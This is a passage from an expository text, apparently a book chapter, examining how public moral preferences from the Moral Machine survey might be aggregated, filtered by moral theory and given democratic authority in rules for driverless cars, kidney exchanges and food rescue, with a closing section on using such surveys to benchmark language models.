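To test the effect of this replacement, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with a vote among the individual models. They used the *Borda count*, in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets more points the higher it is ranked. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the average vector nearly always chose what most of the models preferred, even when a minority preferred the other option.

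The test also does not show that the models describe the visitors well. In a simulation with ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 comparisons per voter did so 92.4%. The Moral Machine's visitors made about 14 comparisons each, and the models had 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers. That is plausible for random mistakes, but a bias that most visitors share does not cancel out. If a forced choice makes people favour doctors when they would rather have ignored occupation, the average vector will favour doctors too. Noothigattu and colleagues also question whether gender and profession should help decide who lives.

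The average also doesn't quite give everyone an equal vote, because people who are certain count for more than people who are torn. In this model, a visitor who applies a rule strictly gets larger weights than one who applies the same rule but sometimes hesitates, and larger weights pull the average further.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens to a minority when a system averages weight vectors. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that there are two groups, that everyone within a group agrees, and that every vector has length 1.

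Suppose that 70% of a town's residents care only that driverless cars are fast, and the other 30% care only about how much room the cars leave for cyclists. Each person's preferences can be written as a vector, with the weight on speed first and the weight on room second. The majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1). The average across all residents is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

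Now the town has to choose between two driving programs, one faster and one that leaves more room. The groups disagree, so the town uses the average vector, which gives speed a weight of 0.7 and room a weight of 0.3. The minority gets the program that leaves more room only if the gain in room is more than about 2.3 times the gain in speed.

If cases are spread evenly over all directions, the angles between the vectors determine how often this happens. The two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, and the average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's. The minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the second angle divided by the first, which is 23.2 / 90, or about 26%. That is slightly less than the minority's 30% share of the people.

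The gap grows as the groups' preferences diverge. Suppose the minority also dislikes fast cars, so its vector is (−0.87, 0.5) and the groups are now 150 degrees apart. The average is about (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 18.8 / 150 of the disputes, or about 12.5%.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputes the 30% minority wins |
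|---|---|---|
| **30 degrees** | 17% | 29.6% |
| **90 degrees** | 50% | 25.8% |
| **150 degrees** | 83% | 12.5% |

This is a bad property for an aggregation rule. The minority gets almost exactly its share when the groups nearly agree and it hardly needs protection, but less than half its share when they disagree about most cases. This happens because much of the minority's weight then goes into cancelling part of the majority's wish for speed. That shortens the average arrow without turning it very far, and only the arrow's direction affects the car's choices.

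Averaging is still better for the minority than majority voting. If the town's residents voted separately on every pair of programs, the 70% would win every dispute. Averaging lets the minority win when it has a lot at stake and the majority has very little. It falls short of proportionality, the standard Feffer and colleagues use, but majority voting falls much further short.

### When people answer strategically

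The discussion so far has assumed that people answer honestly. If their answers determined how cars behave, people would have a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a false report that makes the average equal to its own true preference vector.

In the 90-degree example, the majority would report (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0), pretending to want cars to pass cyclists closely when it doesn't care either way. The average becomes 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), which is about (0.63, 0). The result no longer reflects the minority's concern for cyclists, so the majority wins every dispute.

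The minority can exaggerate too, but it has fewer people to do it with. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. In every equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists as long as the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, one side always has a reason to change its report.

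They argue informally that group members would not have to coordinate, as long as each knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That seems a lot to expect of ordinary survey respondents, and the Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to lie, since nobody was going to program a car with their answers. A motorists' association or a carmaker could manipulate the result more easily by telling its members or customers how to answer. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses manipulation of all three choices, including standing and measurement. Changing whose preferences count could be much more effective than exaggerating preferences.

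Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Under the first, *random dictatorship*, the system picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everybody. Nobody gains by lying, because anyone's answer might become the rule. A 30% minority also has a 30% chance of getting its way. But in the example, cyclists have a 70% chance of getting nothing, and the system ignores the preferences of everyone except the person picked. Economists have called such schemes "unattractive" for leaving too much to chance. A city could pick a new person for each case so that one draw doesn't decide them all, but then cyclists could never predict what a car would do.

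The other option is to use the median of each weight instead of the average. The median is the middle value when all the values are in order, so one person with extreme views can't move it much. But if 70% of people give a weight of 0 to room for cyclists, the median is 0. The majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, which makes this method worse for the minority than averaging.

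### Letting a minority block the worst options

All of these methods select a single winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead ask which options a society should consent to. There may be many such options, one or none, and someone else chooses among them later. Each voter says how much they like each option and which ones they find acceptable. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for ruling an option out.

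The first is that too few people accept it. Society sets an approval threshold, such as half the voters, and drops every option below it. Dong and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the application and could be 40% in one setting and 90% in another.

A threshold alone can't protect a minority, because it doesn't distinguish between 30% who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons and 30% who all consider it one of the worst. The second reason for ruling out an option is therefore that a united minority objects to it. In the basic version, a group can block an option if two conditions hold:

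- Every member of the group finds the option unacceptable.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

Suppose there are 100 driving policies and cyclists are 30% of the voters. The cyclists can block a policy if none of them accepts it and there are more than 70 others that they all prefer to it. If they all rank the policies in the same order, they can block the 29 they rank lowest, however everyone else votes.

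On its own, this veto lets through options that hardly anyone likes, as long as the opponents aren't united. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version in which a group's power grows as fewer people accept the option. The group's power is the number of its members divided by the number of voters who accept the option, and the group can block the option if this power is greater than 1 minus the share of options that all its members prefer to it. If the other 70% all accept a policy, the cyclists' power is 30/70, or about 0.43, and they can block their worst 42 policies. A group of 10% gains much less, since it could already block its worst 9 policies and can now block its worst 11. A majority can block anything that all its members find unacceptable, so at least half of the voters approve of every surviving option.

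The third reason is that a clearly better option exists. If everyone accepts some of the options, the procedure drops the others. If no option is acceptable to everyone, it compares the options in pairs. In each pair, a voter supports the option they accept over the one they don't, or the one they prefer if they accept neither. Because of circles like Condorcet's, there may not be a single best option, so the procedure keeps every option that beats or ties each of the others, either directly or through a chain of wins or ties.

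Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 60 sets of 100 policies, using weights learned from 137 people's answers to Moral Machine dilemmas. In all 60 sets, the basic veto on its own let through at least one policy that fewer than half of the voters approved of, while the second veto, which takes approval into account, never did. Each set contained at least one policy that everyone accepted, but the majority threshold and both vetoes also let through policies that not everyone accepted. When they combined the second veto with the test for clearly better options, only policies that everyone accepted remained.

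This result may be too optimistic. Dong and colleagues generated the approvals from the learned weights, for example by counting each person's highest-scoring policies as acceptable, rather than from asking the 137 people which policies they would accept. A generous cut-off makes unanimity easier to reach.

The veto also added no protection for minorities in these data, because a simple majority threshold never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked with the basic veto. In 60 similar sets about priorities for kidney patients, based on a survey of 301 people, the majority threshold let through such a policy 37 times. So how well majority approval protects minorities depends on the population. The Moral Machine's visitors mostly agree about the features the site includes, and its characters don't include cyclists, so the result from its data is weak evidence about whether a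 veto would matter for passing distance.

Another difficulty with giving cyclists this kind of veto is that it depends on the list of options. If cyclists prefer 80 of 100 policies to a certain policy, they can block it under the basic veto. If a carmaker then adds 100 policies that cyclists like even less, they prefer only 80 of 200, or 40%, and can no longer block it. The people who write the list therefore need as much scrutiny as those who count the votes.

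Dong and colleagues' framework implies that everyone affected should have a vote and that united minorities should also have a veto, but it does not give extra power to the people who bear the most risk. The veto grows with the size of the group, so if wheelchair users were 1% of a city's voters, they could block only about the worst 1% of policies, however much the rest endangered them.

### Using public preferences only to break ties

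A more modest approach uses public preferences only to decide what a more widely accepted goal leaves open. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this with simulated kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In an exchange, each patient has a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and the software looks for swaps between pairs that will get kidneys to as many patients as possible.

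Sometimes several solutions help the same number of patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type B patients has to wait. The standard software picks between them according to technical details of how it searches, which creates a moral default that nobody chose.

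Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk which facts about patients should and should not affect priority. Age was the fact people most often said should count (80 mentions for, 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably increased its mentions. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen 94.0% of the time, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen 6.4% of the time.

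To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score. In their model, the probability that people choose one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and a similar patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, so the model predicts that people choose the first patient about 81% of the time (1 / 1.236). People might be nearly unanimous about a small difference, so the scores don't show that saving the first patient is more than four times as valuable.

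For this reason, the software uses the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the solutions with at least that many for the one with the highest total weight, so it would never save two favoured patients instead of three others.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 61.7% of the pairs found a match with or without the weights, but with them the most favoured patients found one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, the results hardly changed. This is an advantage over averaging, because only the order of the survey's scores has to be right.

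Breaking ties is a bigger power than it sounds, though. Nearly the whole effect of the public's opinions about age and drinking fell on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. An older patient with type O blood would wait longer because of judgments by people who had nothing at stake.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part, and whoever makes the judgments to have expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also doubt that medical training helps much with questions such as whether it should matter that a patient has small children. This suggests that doctors should supply the facts but should not decide alone how much those facts count.

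For driverless cars, the equivalent would be to minimise total deaths first and consult the public only when two programs would cause equally many. Awad and colleagues' Programs A and B tie in this way, but nearly all of B's victims are cyclists. If most voters travel by car and vote for their own safety, they will choose B. A tie-breaking rule limits how many people the public's preferences can harm, but not which people, so it still matters who votes.

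### Letting the people affected build the rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues gave the vote to people with direct experience of the decision. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its employees chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations had received 70% of the donations. A fairer distribution could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

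The 23 people who took part over a year were employees, volunteers, donors and staff of the recipient organisations. The factors they weighed, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the last donation, came from earlier interviews with the same kinds of people. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a weight for each factor from the answers, much as Noothigattu and colleagues' system did.

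Participants could then write their own scoring rule and compare it with the learned one. This exposed inconsistencies, such as those of one volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their own rule. One of the five did so even though the learned model matched his answers better (90% against 76%), because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not review their own weights and reject them.

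For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The software shows an employee the top twelve with an explanation, and the employee decides who receives the donation. In a test on past donations, the collective rule distributed food more fairly than the employees had, without making deliveries less efficient.

All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Averaging their suggestions gave the employees 46% of the votes, the recipient organisations 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15% of the votes. Even the donors mostly agreed that they should have the least influence, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

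This is a sensible way to divide the votes, but it has the circularity that Baum describes, because only the participants could decide on the division, and the people who eat the food weren't among them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit more people from minorities and to look for ways to include clients.

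Food donation is also an easier case than traffic. The employees of 412 Food Rescue knew the whole operation, and their goal of feeding people in need overlapped with everyone else's. A carmaker with 46% of the votes on passing distance would have a commercial reason to favour its passengers. Lee and colleagues recruited the recipients, volunteers and donors by emailing the organisation's contact list, and a carmaker that did the same would reach mostly customers.

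## How moral philosophy tests public preferences

An aggregation rule can only combine the preferences people give it. If most people in a country would rather a car hit a foreigner than a fellow citizen, an accurate survey and a fair voting rule will produce a car that puts foreigners at greater risk. Someone has to decide whether such a preference should count. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject two extreme positions, that driverless cars should do whatever the public wants and that public attitudes should have no bearing on what the cars do.

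### Doing what most people want

The Moral Machine team did not go as far as the first position. It offered the three strongest preferences in its data (for sparing humans, more lives and the young) as building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers eventually rejected them. But strength is a poor way to choose between preferences because, as Savulescu and colleagues point out, the order changes from region to region. Respondents from the Eastern cluster of countries cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young, while those from the Southern cluster cared nearly as much about sparing people of high status as about sparing the young. A carmaker that wanted to program the strongest preferences would first have to decide which region's preferences to use.

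A more serious problem is that some preferences should carry no weight, however strong they are. The website never asked visitors to choose between ethnic groups, religions or nationalities, but smaller studies with trolley cases have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, social class or disability. Not long ago, most people in many societies believed that women should be subordinate to men, and an accurate survey would have recorded that belief as the public's view. Savulescu and colleagues add that future generations may find some of today's intuitions just as prejudiced, perhaps including the priority of humans over animals.

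There is also a logical gap between what people prefer and what machines ought to do. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) trace this gap through several attempts to teach machines values. The argument "few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" fails because its premise reports what people do, while its conclusion is about what is right. Philosophers call this the *naturalistic fallacy*. The step from "most people would spare the young" to "cars ought to spare the young" has the same gap. A designer can close it by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, but then has to defend that premise. Kim and colleagues think it is plainly false, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

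Kim and colleagues argue that leaving race out of the Moral Machine was already an ethical choice, even if a designer might say that it keeps racial bias out of the car. The data no longer describe the culture accurately, because they omit a bias that many people have, and nobody has checked the remaining preferences on ethical grounds. This seems right, because designers who drop race on the grounds that counting it would be wrong owe people a reason for keeping age or status.

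Kim and colleagues would start from ethical principles and use observation to find out what the principles require in practice. Suppose the principle is that a car must not frighten cyclists without good reason. Engineers can't apply it until they have asked cyclists which passing distances frighten them. The cyclists' answers are evidence about the effects of close passing, so it doesn't matter if drivers outnumber cyclists nine to one.

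Another objection to following the public is that ordinary people don't know enough. Savulescu and colleagues include it in their case against the first position, saying that policymakers should be better informed and more competent moral judges, and that a referendum would discard their expertise. The objection combines a claim about factual knowledge with one about moral judgment. Most people do know little about how fast a car can stop or how badly it injures a cyclist at a given speed, but a researcher can tell them before asking the question. It is much less clear whether experts are also better at judging whose safety should take priority.

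### Leaving it to moral theory

The British philosopher John Harris would give the survey results no role. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the Moral Machine work "useless" and saying it is "outrageous in the extreme" that citizens or corporations might decide who dies based on mere preference. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has suggested, about ethics in general, that we forget our particular moral judgments altogether. He thinks they probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist.

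Harris has a point about the word "preference". People don't normally treat the question of who may be killed as a matter of taste, and a click on a website doesn't record their reasons. But in the quoted passage, Harris objects to deciding such matters by sampling people's preferences. That objection doesn't rule out public influence by other means.

A programmer who turned from surveys to moral theory would also find several theories that disagree. Nearly all of them treat people as equals, but they differ on what that means. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally. Followers of Kant appeal to a dignity that all people share, and strict egalitarians want everyone to face the same risk. In Foot's tram case, a utilitarian must steer towards the one man rather than the five, while some philosophers who believe in strict duties think this is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably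 toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of survival. Policymakers free to choose among these theories could pick the one that matched what they already believed.

Most moral theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, so excluding the public's intuitions leaves only those of a few philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues call this replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Relying on philosophers' intuitions might still be better if they were more reliable than other people's.

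### Are philosophers better judges?

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Both programs would save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people each program would save, while others read how many would die, which for Program A was 600. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way.

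The table shows what share of participants chose the gamble in the first scenario they saw.

| | Options described as lives saved | Options described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers** | 32% | 79% |
| **Other academics** | 43% | 83% |

The wording shifted philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and other participants' by 40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Half of the participants were told to think about other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took nearly twice as long over these scenarios, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less affected.

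One objection is that the philosophers may have been reasoning correctly. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "600 will die" could mean that at least 600 will die. The two descriptions would then be different. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should have answered a scenario the same way whether it came first or second, but participants who had just seen the opposite wording moved closer to an even split.

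The order of the questions mattered too. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar by killing one: diverting the boxcar with a switch, and pushing or dropping somebody into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that they are less easily swayed than their colleagues.

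Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, 62% supported the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. If so, the principle is partly a product of the judgments it is supposed to check, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct intuitions with principles. The later, larger study did not find this effect for the same doctrine (59% and 62%), so the effect may be weaker than it first appeared.

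Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people, and their results slightly favor the philosophers. In one story, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Lay people agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. This is weak evidence that philosophers do better, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. Across all five stories, framing influenced both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell in advance in which cases philosophers will do better.

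Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers and other groups did. These findings support having philosophers test arguments for a moral default, but not letting their gut reactions replace everyone else's.

Expertise would not make public attitudes irrelevant. In a democracy, a policy is legitimate only if the public has some part in making it. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a law can be legitimate without being popular, for example when elected representatives pass it. But they still see some reason to favour a policy that matches what people want, though other reasons can outweigh it. They also think an intuition shared across many cultures deserves some trust, unless someone can trace it to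 prejudice or bias.

### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

Their alternative adapts *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The American political philosopher John Rawls outlined the method in 1951. A person who believes that only consequences matter, but is also sure that Foot's judge must not frame an innocent man, has to revise one belief or the other.

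Philosophers usually apply the method to one person's beliefs. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, or CREP, starts from the judgments of a whole population. It also leaves the theories as they are, because its purpose is to find a policy that people can defend from several points of view, without first settling which theory is true. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect data on public attitudes and screen out answers that are unreliable or unrepresentative.
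2. Deliberators compare the remaining attitudes with several moral theories, as well as with existing principles and professional guidelines.
3. Members of the public deliberate in bodies such as citizens' juries where possible, and policymakers and experts then work out a policy, taking those discussions into account.
4. The policy goes to the ordinary democratic process.

Screening means checking that answers don't depend on the order of the questions, irrelevant wording or a passing mood. Participants must understand the issue and have time to think, and the sample must reflect the whole population. Savulescu and colleagues also want to know whether people act on what they say. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, since a woman who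 would continue the pregnancy has less reason to take the test. Savulescu and colleagues suggest using small behavioural studies to correct large surveys.

This kind of correction could do harm when applied to cars. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of one kind of car but preferred to buy another. If researchers treated what people prefer to buy as their real view, they would replace a moral judgment with self-interest. People often fail to do what they think is right, and a moral default might help them do it.

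A preference gains support from each moral theory it fits. If a policy fits neither the public's intuitions nor most reasonable theories, the deliberators drop it. They also drop an intuition that all or most of the theories rule out, even if nearly everyone shares it. Savulescu and colleagues think a policy that fits several theories is easier to justify to people who disagree about ethics, and safer if nobody knows which theory is correct.

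### Four preferences and three theories

Savulescu and colleagues test four public preferences against simple versions of three moral theories. In the Kantian version, human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. In the utilitarian version, the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. In the contractualist version, it is the one people would make behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian. The preference about disability comes from separate research on emergencies, because the Moral Machine had no disabled characters.

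| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Save more people** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Save women before men** | No | No | No |
| **Save the young before the old** | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large |
| **Save non-disabled before disabled people** | No | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Only for extremely severe disability |

The public preference for *saving more people* passes the philosophical test, except on the Kantian view. Suppose a car must hit either five people or one, and you don't know which of the six you are. Your chance of surviving is 5/6, or about 83%, if the car always saves the larger group, and 50% if it tosses a coin. On one reading of the Kantian view, everyone should get an equal chance. But in a study about scarce intensive care, only two of 109 participants would toss a coin to decide between saving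 one life and saving five. On another reading, which Savulescu and colleagues find in the German ethics commission's report, a car may not change course to sacrifice somebody who was not involved.

*Sex* fails because none of the three theories supports counting it. On the utilitarian view, Savulescu and colleagues say, sex is irrelevant to the extent that it has no robust link to well-being. But women live about five years longer than men on average, so a utilitarian who favours the young because they have more years left has some reason to favour women too, if only slightly. The agreement between the theories is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

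Moral theories disagree about *age*. A young person usually has more life ahead, which matters to the utilitarian and probably to someone behind the veil of ignorance, but the Kantian would ignore age. In the intensive-care study, participants who had to choose between two infants mostly saved the one with the longer life expectancy if the difference was large, but preferred a coin toss if it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that it might be right to save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, but to toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

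*Disability* shows how a widespread preference can rest on a factual mistake. Participants in the same research always put non-disabled people first, even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian could agree only if disability made people's lives worse. Surveys suggest that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives, and most other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. So experts can be misinformed in the same way as the public. Behind the veil of ignorance, people might well toss a coin to choose between a blind person and a sighted one, but save a conscious person before a permanently unconscious one. That exception hardly matters for cars, because permanently unconscious people won't be among the pedestrians.

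### Where the procedure gives no answer

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread intuition that only some moral theories support. Age is one such case, and also the issue on which surveys disagree most. Responsibility is another. If a pedestrian steps out illegally, a utilitarian considers only the consequences of cars giving such people less protection, while a contractualist can also ask what the pedestrian deserves. The procedure therefore gives the clearest guidance when the theories agree, which tends to be when policymakers needed the least help.

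CREP's proponents suggest breaking such ties by giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views. But those views are already in the data. If most people favour the young, that preference would count once as an attitude and again through the extra weight given to utilitarianism. This double counting could bring back the majority rule that CREP was meant to avoid.

The result also depends on which theories are on the list. Two of the three support saving more people, but if strict egalitarianism were added, only two of four would. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, though they recognise that a list with no relation to public opinion would undermine the policy's legitimacy. The three theories in their example all come from European and American philosophy, which is an awkward basis for judging preferences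 they describe as global.

Even a single theory can support two answers. Driving Programs A and B cause the same number of deaths, but nearly all of B's victims are cyclists. Someone behind the veil who only wants the best chance of surviving has no reason to prefer either program, because the total is the same. But Rawls also argued for arranging society to benefit its worst-off members. If cyclists are a small minority, each of them faces a much higher risk under B, so a contractualist who gives priority to the people at greatest risk would choose A. Whoever summarizes contractualism for the deliberators may therefore decide how much risk cyclists face.

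The people who screen preferences have similar power. Those who think disability is a mere difference, like left-handedness, would discard the preference for non-disabled people as prejudice before anyone compared it with a theory, while others would keep it. Savulescu and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Their screening of the Moral Machine data was lenient. They judged the preferences robust because the results were similar across demographic groups and didn't change between written and pictorial versions. But Bigman and Gray's participants mostly chose to ignore gender when given the option, so a stricter screener would have removed the preference for women at the first step.

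CREP can include lay people, marginalised groups and the people most affected by a decision, but a fairly small group makes the final recommendation. Savulescu and colleagues consider this unavoidable for a technically complex policy. It would help if the group had to publish which data it discarded, which theories it used and why, so that cyclists who lost out could challenge each choice.

### Who has the authority to decide?

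Suppose a carmaker hires excellent philosophers, and they work out the fairest distance for its cars to keep when passing cyclists. A cyclist could accept that the distance is fair and still ask what gave the company the right to set it. Himmelreich regards trolley cases as a distraction from this kind of question, and argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) that moral philosophy and social science are both insufficient. We should neither deduce a car's behaviour from one moral theory nor expect surveys to tell us everything. People make these decisions together, which makes them a subject for political philosophy.

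Himmelreich raises three concerns. The first is reasonable pluralism, which means that sensible, well-informed people still disagree about ethics. The second is individual agency, since a rule for everybody limits how far people can act on their own values. The third is legitimate authority, or who may impose a rule on people who reasonably reject it. A parliament can have this authority even when its decision is second best. Cyclists who dislike the law can campaign against it and vote out its supporters, but they have no such vote over the philosophers who work for a company.

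This makes CREP useful, but only as advice to a body that has authority for other reasons. It also exposes a tension in the proposal. Savulescu and colleagues say that a preference should not prevail, however widespread, when several ethical perspectives firmly agree against it, but also that the resulting policies are ultimately subject to the will of the people. If a parliament voted to make cars spare women before men, the law would be wrong under the first principle but apparently allowed under the second. The best reading is probably that the law would be legitimate but wrong, unless it violated a constitutional right to equal treatment.

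A legislator can't tell from Himmelreich's argument how to vote, so someone still has to do the moral reasoning. A vote also gives traffic rules incomplete authority, because children and foreign visitors are exposed to the rules but can't vote on them. Their protection depends on legislators caring whether a rule is right as well as whether it is popular.

### Survey answers as a test for machines

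Some computer scientists use survey answers to measure how ethical a machine is. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that this misunderstands what moral dilemmas are for. A *benchmark* is a set of data and a way to score a system's performance on it. In an image-recognition benchmark, the correct label for a picture of a cat is "cat". When the data are answers to moral dilemmas, the "correct" label is only what most respondents chose, so a high score shows that the machine agrees with the majority.

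Philosophers invented these cases for another purpose. They change one detail at a time to find out which detail changes people's reactions, and then look for an explanation. Foot's runaway tram, for example, was part of an argument about abortion. LaCroix treats the conclusion of such an exercise as conditional, in the form "if you have these intuitions, then this explains them." Dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so they can't be used to judge whether a machine chose correctly.

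Someone who believes there are no moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that the Moral Machine data would then be the right tool, but objects that researchers tend to measure acceptance and report it as ethics. A company could do the same by advertising a car as "ethical" because it scored well on a set of trolley cases.

LaCroix goes too far in saying that such cases have no right answers. Foot thought that the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and a car that killed five people to save a cat would fail by almost anyone's standards. A benchmark limited to cases on which the public and all the main theories agree could catch gross errors, but it would not cover age, on which they disagree.

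People were confusing agreement with ethics before today's language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the criticism of Delphi, a model that learned to judge everyday situations from a large collection of people's moral judgments. Those people came from a narrow range of backgrounds, yet the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment and not just as a summary of the judgments it learned from. The review also notes that language models tend to exaggerate the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment. Where people lean towards one option, a model may choose it almost every time.

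In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 versions of language models, most released in 2024 and 2025. Takemoto calculated the nine average effects for each model and measured their distance from the human ones as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. The distance was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human average.

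Takemoto says this measures agreement with an aggregate preference, not with a universal moral standard. But Takemoto also says the results let designers weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability", which treats agreement with a preference as a measure of ethics, the shift LaCroix warns about. On this measure, a model that ignored social status would score worse than an otherwise identical one that favoured executives as much as the website's visitors did.

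Survey data are more useful when researchers treat them only as a description. For *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci had four models, now fairly old, play robots that must decide whom to help first. For example, a rehabilitation robot has time for either a chief executive or a homeless patient, and a ticket machine can rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller. The models made 57,600 decisions in scenarios set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

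Ng and Kasneci tested whether the models' choices differed between countries in the same way as the Moral Machine data. If visitors from Mexico favoured high-status people more than visitors from Japan did, a model matches when it also favours them more in the Mexican setting than in the Japanese one. The score is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by all pairs, including ties. It was 0.086, or only about 74 more matches than reversals among 864 pairs.

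Some of the findings would be worrying whatever the public thinks. In nine of 16 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the homeless patient the session in all 100 runs, but in 14 of 16 tests it rebooked the celebrity in all 100. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify both. Even a robot that followed the country data perfectly would favour the executive more strongly in Mexico than in Japan, and a homeless patient in Mexico could fairly object. Ng and Kasneci say that the data are not moral ground truth and may reflect existing power structures. They propose that the organisations that deploy the robots decide whom to help first, in consultation with the communities concerned and within the limits of people's rights.

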